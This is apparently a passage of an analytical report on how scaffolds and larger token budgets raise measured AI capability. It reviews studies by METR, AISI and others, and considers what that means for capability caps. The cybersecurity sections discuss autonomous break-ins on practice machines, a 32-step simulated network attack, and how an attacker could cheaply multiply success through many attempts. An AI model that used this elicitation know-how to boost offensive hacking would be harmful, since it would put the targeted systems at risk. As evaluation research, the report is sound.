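METR lists reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks of a suitable difficulty for these agents, and for some task families it had checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task. This could exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw pretrained model, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high.

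Other limits suggest that the result understates the possible gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered imitation of examples but not reinforcement learning. METR also left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks did not specifically test dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI had perhaps done less to improve and where more easy gains remained. GPT-4 was also a weak agent by current standards. The result is good evidence that training the model to act as an agent mattered more than scaffolding in 2023, but it is a poor guide to what a scaffold can do for a model from 2026.

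### Which parts of a scaffold help

More recent experiments add one component at a time. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. They tested each addition with two strong Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the system writes a whole program from scratch to match the behaviour of an existing one.

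Dedicated tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Subagents designed for the task, which studied the original program, compared outputs and reviewed the result, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. A to-do list helped only slightly. Subagents with general roles such as "architecture design" made the results worse. Automatically shortening the context cut the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. This saved more than half of the input tokens but probably discarded details that the model needed later.

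All the components together added 7.4 points for Qwen and 6.2 for DeepSeek, less than the sum of their separate gains. Much of the benefit seems to have come from better-directed effort. In one task, rebuilding the data-processing program jq, the model with the minimal scaffold ran the original program 133 times to study it and produced a copy that passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%.

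Rewording a model's instructions may help less than changing its memory, tools and surrounding code. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin and colleagues built a system that automatically revises its own scaffold using records of earlier runs. Long-term memory added 5.6 points to the score, tools added 3.3, and the code between the model and its tools added 2.2. The revised system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, lowered the score by 2.3 points when used alone. These results are for strong models already trained to follow instructions, which may gain less from elaborate prompting.

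### Evidence for large effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. Starace published the hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold.

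The three scaffolds were ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor. In planner-actor-rater, one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews progress. In planner-then-executor, the model must write a complete plan before it can use any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart on the same questions.

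Across all models on the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. But after a tool error, ReAct reached the right answer only 38% of the time, while planner-actor-rater did so 57% of the time and planner-then-executor 51%. These recovery rates would fit the arithmetic of step reliability, though Starace did not establish why the structured scaffolds recovered more often.

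The 28-point figure leaves out attempts disrupted by a software fault that affected only Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and, in Starace's statistical model, gave Opus almost identical gains over ReAct, so the tools could account for much of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that required a written plan may have made up for reasoning the model would normally have done by itself.

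*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim: on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are similar in ability. Its main examples use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must resolve, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, whereas six leading models in SEAL were only 4.9 points apart. These scores come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

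Zhang and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold designed for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 percentage points. Removing tools can also improve performance. The software company Vercel reported raising an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

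They then ran their own experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by only 2.5 to 5. Their design favoured this result, because they chose models that were close together on a public ranking and deliberately left the minimal scaffold without retries, error recovery or checking of results. The study shows that a bare scaffold can make a model score well below its ability, but a competent assessor would probably not use one.

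Some of the largest gaps involve small models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues' study of six open-source scaffolds and three lightweight coding models. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, one model's solve rate differed by as much as 44 percentage points between scaffolds.

### Evidence for small effects

METR's February 2026 test compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good. Claude Code and Codex did not significantly improve on METR's default scaffolds in time horizon. METR had already tried Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvement.

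METR looked for faults that could have held the commercial products back. It read transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse, and corrected the score where the scoring program had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with a limit of 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

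Judging by the transcripts, the results may have been disappointing because both products are mostly used by people who check the work as it proceeds, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end after the plan had turned out badly, and submitted a poor solution. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could help moderately. It didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specially trained for Codex, but it doubts that using it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

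Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a corrected version of the test with 642 tasks, using mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with more tools, Pi and OpenCode. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3's scores varied by only 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. But Inkling's varied by 7.5 points, from 84.1% in Pi to 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

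Dan and colleagues calculate that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in results, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These figures describe variation in individual passes and failures, most of which depends on the task and on chance, so the 0.3% doesn't prove that scaffolds hardly matter. The choice of model also explained very little, yet Inkling's average score was more than eight points below Kimi K3's. The test was also nearly too easy for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added more than about four points to their worst scores.

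Vats and Golev (2026) used harder tasks in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and solution rates ranged from 38% to 50%. With the same model, rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest, though part of that gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens.

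The study used only 50 tasks, so it is weak evidence that scaffolds make no difference. The largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, had a 95% confidence interval of zero to 18 points. The study does show that a scaffold can be far more expensive without being much more capable.

### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that a poor scaffold can hide a model's ability, but replacing a competent scaffold with a better one adds little. Most of the very large gaps involve a scaffold that was bare or badly suited to the test. The small differences that METR found involve scaffolds that people had already refined for similar work.

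How much variance a study attributes to the model or the scaffold also depends on which models it includes. Zhang and colleagues chose models of nearly equal ability, which made the model look unimportant, whereas a study that includes both very old and very new models will make it look decisive. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, submitted over almost three years. The model appeared to account for 53% of the variation in the agents' ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular combination for the rest. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could not show whether a high score came from a good model or a good scaffold.

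Bulut then kept only a subset of 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold contained at least two models. In this subset, the model accounted for 81% and the scaffold for 14%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% on the scaffold's share. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work and has a better balance of model and scaffold combinations, the model accounted for 88% and the scaffold for 8%.

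Scaffolding can have an important effect even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation in results. Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench imply that, on a task with a 50% chance of success, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises that chance to just over 61%. For a certificate, this 11-point gain matters more than the larger differences between models.

Some reported effects are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing one scaffold setting shifted GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks by 27 points. But when the researchers repeated an identical run with a Claude Sonnet model, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of only two tasks.

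The best scaffold also depends on the model. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific research tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex. Such effects would largely cancel in an average across models, even though the choice of scaffold was important for each one. *MedicalHarness* (2026) likewise found no scaffold that was best across models and medical tasks. In that study, the scaffold explained 12% of the variance, and its interaction with the model explained another 12%.

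### Do newer models gain less?

If models learn to recover from errors by themselves, scaffolds should become less important. Some results on coding tests support this. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The lead of another scaffold, SWE-agent, fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

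The newer model had fewer failures left to fix, but that doesn't fully explain the decline. OpenHands eliminated about 29% of the failures that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in mini-SWE-agent, but only about 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. A more serious problem is that all the older model's gains are measured from a single reported score of 52.8%. Bulut discarded that run because its published task-by-task results contradict the score. The error may be in the results file, but the size of the decline depends on whether the score is correct.

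Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage narrowed from 6 points to 2.7 across successive Qwen models. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the early DeepSeek-R1 very little and the middle models more, but the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. This pattern resembles the step-reliability table, where the weakest and strongest models gain least from the same scaffold.

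Starace disputes the general claim. One hypothesis, published in advance, was that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results contradicted it. On GAIA's easier questions, with disrupted attempts removed, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank with capability, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

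The qualifications about ReAct's tools and the missing reasoning apply here too. Starace also compared larger and smaller models of roughly the same generation, not older models with their successors. GPT-5.5, which was also very capable, showed little sensitivity at either level. The experiment refutes a rule that stronger models always gain less, but given these limits it doesn't establish that they generally gain more.

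Differences in task difficulty explain much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. When Hu and colleagues tested models on writing whole programs (ProgramBench) instead of repairing software (SWE-bench Pro), the trend reversed, and only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 8.8 on ProgramBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 0.6 and 7.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models specifically for software repair, which would leave less for the scaffold to improve.

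The spread seems to narrow on a fixed type of task as models master it, but it can widen again on harder tasks. This complicates a capability cap, because a danger threshold is most useful near the limit of what current models can do, where a better scaffold is likely to make the most difference. A small spread on a nearly solved coding test is weak evidence that the spread will be small on a task the model completes a third of the time.

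### Gains over a well-run assessment

If the assessor has already used a good scaffold, switching to the best one will raise a model's score by much less than the difference between the best and worst scaffolds, because the certified score already includes most of that difference. Inkling's scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds, but an assessor who used mini-SWE-agent would have missed only 1.7. With Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, Claude Code beat the minimal scaffold by 9.5 points, but it beat Hu and colleagues' scaffold, which has a handful of added components, by only 2.1.

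The same correction applies to the automatically written scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. These scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 27.5 points, and the strongest took it past the full-sized GPT-5.4 on all four tests. But both models' baseline scores came from direct calls with no scaffold, so an assessor who had made some effort would already have found part of that improvement.

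METR's February experiment comes closest to measuring the gain that matters, because it started from scaffolds that an experienced assessor uses. METR gave each model whichever of two scaffolds had worked better for it in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The gain from switching to a commercial product was close to zero, at least on self-contained technical tasks.

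Not every assessment will be this good. The ReAct scaffold in Starace's study was the unmodified default for GAIA in a public evaluation package based on software from the UK's AI Security Institute. A busy assessor might well have used it and reported 56% for Opus 4.7. SEAL was the standard scaffold for comparing models on SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher with a different one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, moving from the improved scaffold to the full one still added 1.5 to 9 points. An assessor who relies on one respectable scaffold could therefore understate a model's score by around ten points, and occasionally by much more. Running even one alternative, as Starace recommends, would reveal many of these cases with little extra work.

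Scaffolds with similar total scores may succeed on different tasks, which comparing totals can miss. Dan and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 in Pi solved 21 tasks that it failed in mini-SWE-agent, and failed 15 that it had solved there, although the totals were less than a point apart. Chance explains some of this, since each combination had only one counted attempt per task. But Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, saw a similar pattern across nine benchmarks. They estimated an 84% probability that the scaffold has more influence than the model on which tasks a system solves. If two scaffolds each break into 30 of the regulator's practice machines, but not the same 30, an attacker who tries both could get into as many as 60.

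## How much does more computing at run time add?

An attacker who tries two scaffolds spends more run-time compute than an assessor who tried one. The attacker could also run a single scaffold for longer or many more times, which takes money but almost no skill. On some tests the extra compute adds nothing, while on others it multiplies the length of the tasks a model can finish.

### One long attempt or many

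A model can use extra tokens serially or in parallel. Serially, it makes one longer attempt, in which it can take more steps, test its work and abandon an approach that has failed. In parallel, it makes several separate attempts at the same task, and a person or program chooses among the results. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a tight token limit can stop a model before the later step or new attempt that would have succeeded.

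A long attempt eventually fills the context window, the most text a model can read at once. Scaffolds get around this limit through compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier steps and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. Hu and colleagues found that shortening the context can lower scores by a few points, but without it no attempt could run to millions of tokens.

The value of parallel attempts follows from a short formula. Suppose a system has a probability p of breaking into one of the regulator's practice machines on any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

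pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 2% chance per attempt, pass@k is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, so a user benefits only if there is a way to identify the right attempt. With a break-in this is easy, because the attacker can see whether an attempt worked. With a hard factual question, the user may have 100 answers, only two of them right. Choosing at random brings the success rate back to 2%, and submitting the most common answer fails whenever some wrong answer turns up more than twice.

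Experiments show the same split. In a July note on measuring capability, METR (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. Where no automatic check existed, choosing among answers by voting or with reward models stopped improving results after several hundred attempts. METR also quotes figures for AlphaCode, which solved almost none of its programming problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million, so a thousandfold increase in tries roughly doubled the share solved.

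### Why an average rises more slowly

An assessor usually knows a model's average success rate over many tasks, and putting that average into the formula gives too high an answer. The table compares two invented sets of 100 practice machines. In both sets, the model breaks into two machines on average if it tries each one once. In the first set, it has a 2% chance of breaking into each machine. In the second, its chance is 10% on 18 machines, 1% on another 18, 0.1% on another 18, and zero on the other 46.

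| Attempts per machine | Break-ins expected, all machines equally hard | Break-ins expected, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 100 | 87 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 47 |

In the mixed set, the first few attempts break into the easy machines, leaving later attempts with machines where the chance of success is far smaller. Each tenfold increase in attempts opens up roughly one more group of machines, adding 12 to 18 break-ins. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the number of break-ins rises in a nearly straight line.

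Such lines are common in published results, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people get excited about them because they misread them. Each equal step up a straight line on a log-x chart takes ten times as much computing as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress. The line also doesn't show where the gains will end. In the invented set, they stop at 54 machines, however much computing the attacker uses.

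### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, measured how scores change as the token budget grows. They covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not in every combination. The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. For the other two benchmarks, both on cybersecurity, the team reused AISI's earlier runs of ten models on one and five on the other.

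All six models in the main experiment ran in the same simple ReAct-style scaffold, with three additions:

- Each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier steps.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers. After each one, a standard prompt invited it to refine the answer or try something quite different. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row amounted to the same thing.

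McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the second, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it was told its score instead.

They then compared the score at the study's cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow:

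| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
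| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages over models that behaved very differently, and McFadyen and colleagues give both margins of 10 to 11 points. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems. Each problem is worth more than eight points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Some of the public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

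On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times as large made no practical difference. The models had no tools on this test and nothing to check an answer against, which may fully explain the result. McFadyen and colleagues say it is also possible that the scaffold was unsuitable or that the automatic grader could not recognise better answers.

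A curve can also flatten because the models run out of new answers. In the runs without feedback, the repetition rule ended 92% to 100% of the attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, long before the models had used all their tokens. A scaffold that pushed them towards fresh approaches might have put the remaining budget to use, so these plateaus reflect one simple way of working and don't establish the models' limits. The test for whether a curve was still rising was also lenient, requiring only one point of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models passed it on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

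### A 25% gain or a 1-point gain?

AISI's July summary appears to contradict the paper. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks.

Most of the difference comes from the starting point. The paper starts measuring TerminalBench at 7.3 million tokens, nearly three-quarters of its cap, and SWE-Bench Pro at 16 million, beyond the point where the summary's comparison ends. By then the models had already made most of their gains.

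Those high starting points are converted from limits on time and turns. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations limit the number of turns, to between 50 and 250. McFadyen and colleagues looked up how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have applied, and measured the gain from the top of the resulting range. The bottom of the range is under 1 million tokens for both benchmarks, and the median time limit on TerminalBench is only 15 minutes, so many ordinary evaluations start much closer to the summary's 1 million.

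The summary and the paper probably also use different units. The summary also gives a gain of about 22% on mathematical and academic questions, but the paper's full gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were both under 12 points, so the summary's percentages make sense only as relative increases. The six models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the study's caps, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points, from roughly 53%. An assessor who stopped at 1 million tokens would therefore miss about 13 points on software tasks, compared with about one point at 7 million.

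Readers often can't tell which of these applies to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for their usual budgets, and 42 gave no token limit.

### What feedback contributes

Part of the improvement in the AISI study comes from letting a model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of runs that were right on the first submission with the share that were right on any submission. The difference was 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

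Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. The models could already run code on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, so feedback may have given them less new information there than on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools.

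The results on Humanity's Last Exam look a lot like guessing. The models needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain, and most of those submissions were short. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model that is told when it is wrong can try every option until it finds the right one. Few real users have a way to get a dozen guesses marked.

Even the condition without feedback was generous, because the scoring credited the model with its best answer although the model didn't know which one was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct repair once they had it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions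 recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

How much of these gains an attacker could use depends on the task. Someone breaking into computers gets feedback as reliable as the study's, because a working exploit gives access to the machine. Someone following a model's advice on laboratory work may wait weeks for a result and, if it fails, not know which step went wrong. AISI expects the gains to be strongest in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where a model can check its own work, and weaker where feedback is absent, late or noisy.

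A small experiment separates the effect of feedback from that of extra thinking. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same token budgets on 15 hard programming tasks but had it spend them in different ways:

| Way of spending the tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before one answer | 60% | 73% |
| Several answers, choosing the best | 80% | 78% |
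| One agent revising its answer after feedback | 58% | 93% |
| One agent proposing, another reviewing | 62% | 91% |

At the smallest budget, several quick answers did best because there were too few tokens for a loop to repeat. By 20,000 tokens, both loops had reached about 98% or more, while longer reasoning reached at most 87% under its most favourable settings. With only 15 tasks, each is worth nearly 7 points, so the small differences are not meaningful. At 5,000 tokens, however, the gap between the loops and longer reasoning was three tasks.

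The budget comparisons have another weakness, which affects most curves of this kind. McFadyen and colleagues took the low-budget scores from the early part of long runs. METR notes that these scores match those from runs limited to the lower budget only if the agent works the same way whatever its deadline. An agent that knew it had 64,000 tokens might submit something sooner. The score at the usual budget would then be too low, and the gain from extra tokens somewhat too high. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

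### Depth against breadth

The same data show how best to divide a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole cap with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 tokens |
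| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

In this comparison, a HealthBench answer counts as correct if it scores above a fixed threshold close to the average. This is why the figures look so different from the 0.3-point gain reported earlier.

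Ten short runs did far better than one long run on the two question-and-answer tests, where an attempt takes little compute and its steps don't build on each other. On the other three tests, an attempt must first explore a system or work through a calculation, and a tenth of a small budget is too little to make useful progress. Ten runs overtook one on these tests only near the cap.

These are pass@k scores, so achieving them in practice again requires some way to recognise the right run. The large gain on HealthBench would mostly disappear for a patient who received ten different pieces of advice and could not tell which was best.

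With only a few runs per task, putting the measured success rate into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. With ten runs per task, McFadyen and colleagues instead calculated the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. If one run in ten succeeded, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, compared with 41% from the formula.

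An unreliable grader can produce a false gain by the same arithmetic. If it passes a wrong answer with probability f, the chance that it passes at least one of k wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-mark a sample of answers to Humanity's Last Exam questions, and found that the original grader had wrongly passed one answer out of 2,186. At that error rate, false passes would inflate the score by at most 5 points over 100 attempts and by half a point over ten, compared with a measured gain of 19 points over ten.

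### Cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity combines long tasks with clear feedback, and is one of the areas where a capability cap matters most. AISI tests models on "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text that proves the break-in worked.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in budget is between four and five doublings, each adding more than five points. A gain of this size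 could easily put a model over a regulator's threshold.

The cost is unlikely to stop anyone. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a hundred attempts at a task would cost around $1,000. An attacker would also have a sensible point at which to stop each run. Irregular calculates the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the token budget per run grows, because very short runs rarely succeed, and later rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

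AISI also measures time horizons on these tasks, using an 80% success rate. It normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the best models succeed so often that a horizon can't be calculated. AISI acknowledges that the limit makes the published horizons too low. For example, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

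AISI estimated in July that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set was 12 hours in May and only six tasks were 8 hours or longer. But even a much smaller increase would far exceed the gain METR got from switching to commercial scaffolds.

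Long tasks gain the most because they need the most tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs an estimated 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's own illustration is much steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, so it is only a loose guide.

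Increasing the token budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If a shortage of tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, so other failures must also hold the models back.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why spending per task has risen. Models now do tasks that would take a person longer, and they may also cost more relative to a person on tasks of the same length. Only the second makes AI less economical. A budget that seems excessive for a one-hour task may be modest for a 20-hour one.

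In AISI's exercise The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and steal data from a protected database. AISI's July summary estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, up from the 14 given in its earlier study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. In the earlier study, which tested seven models, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off. AISI stresses that raising the token budget requires no particular technical skill from the operator.

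The best run in the earlier study completed 22 of the 32 steps. By May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. The simulated network has no active defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it, so these results don't show that the models could do the same to a well-guarded company.

### Newer models and larger budgets

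Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed AISI's results. Models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes, and used the extra tokens without solving more tasks. AISI reports that this changed in cybersecurity in about November 2025, when new models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The change may not extend to all technical work, since a larger budget did little for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

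McFadyen and colleagues examined how newer models use the tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, and measured how reliably and efficiently it solved those tasks. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that an average task was almost 50 percentage points more likely to be within the newest model's reach than the oldest's. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

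Savings in tokens were less consistent. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, or two-fifths as many counting only tasks that every model could solve. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear saving. Newer models gain from a large budget mainly because it lets them finish harder tasks, and a test with a small budget would not show this.

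The advantage applies to long runs. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into ten parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run. Someone who tested only parallel runs might conclude that run-time compute was becoming less important.

Because the newest models gain the most from a larger token budget, the budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the trend in cybersecurity horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. These estimates rest on a handful of models. Progress is also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30%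 of tasks, depending on the test.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that the gain from more reasoning tokens depends on what the model learned in training. If a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on tasks that never use more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the model may improve with more tokens only up to about that number, because it has never learned to use more. Tillman thinks this was true of the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. But the model may instead have learned habits that still work at a million tokens or a billion. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and believes that developers began to achieve it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

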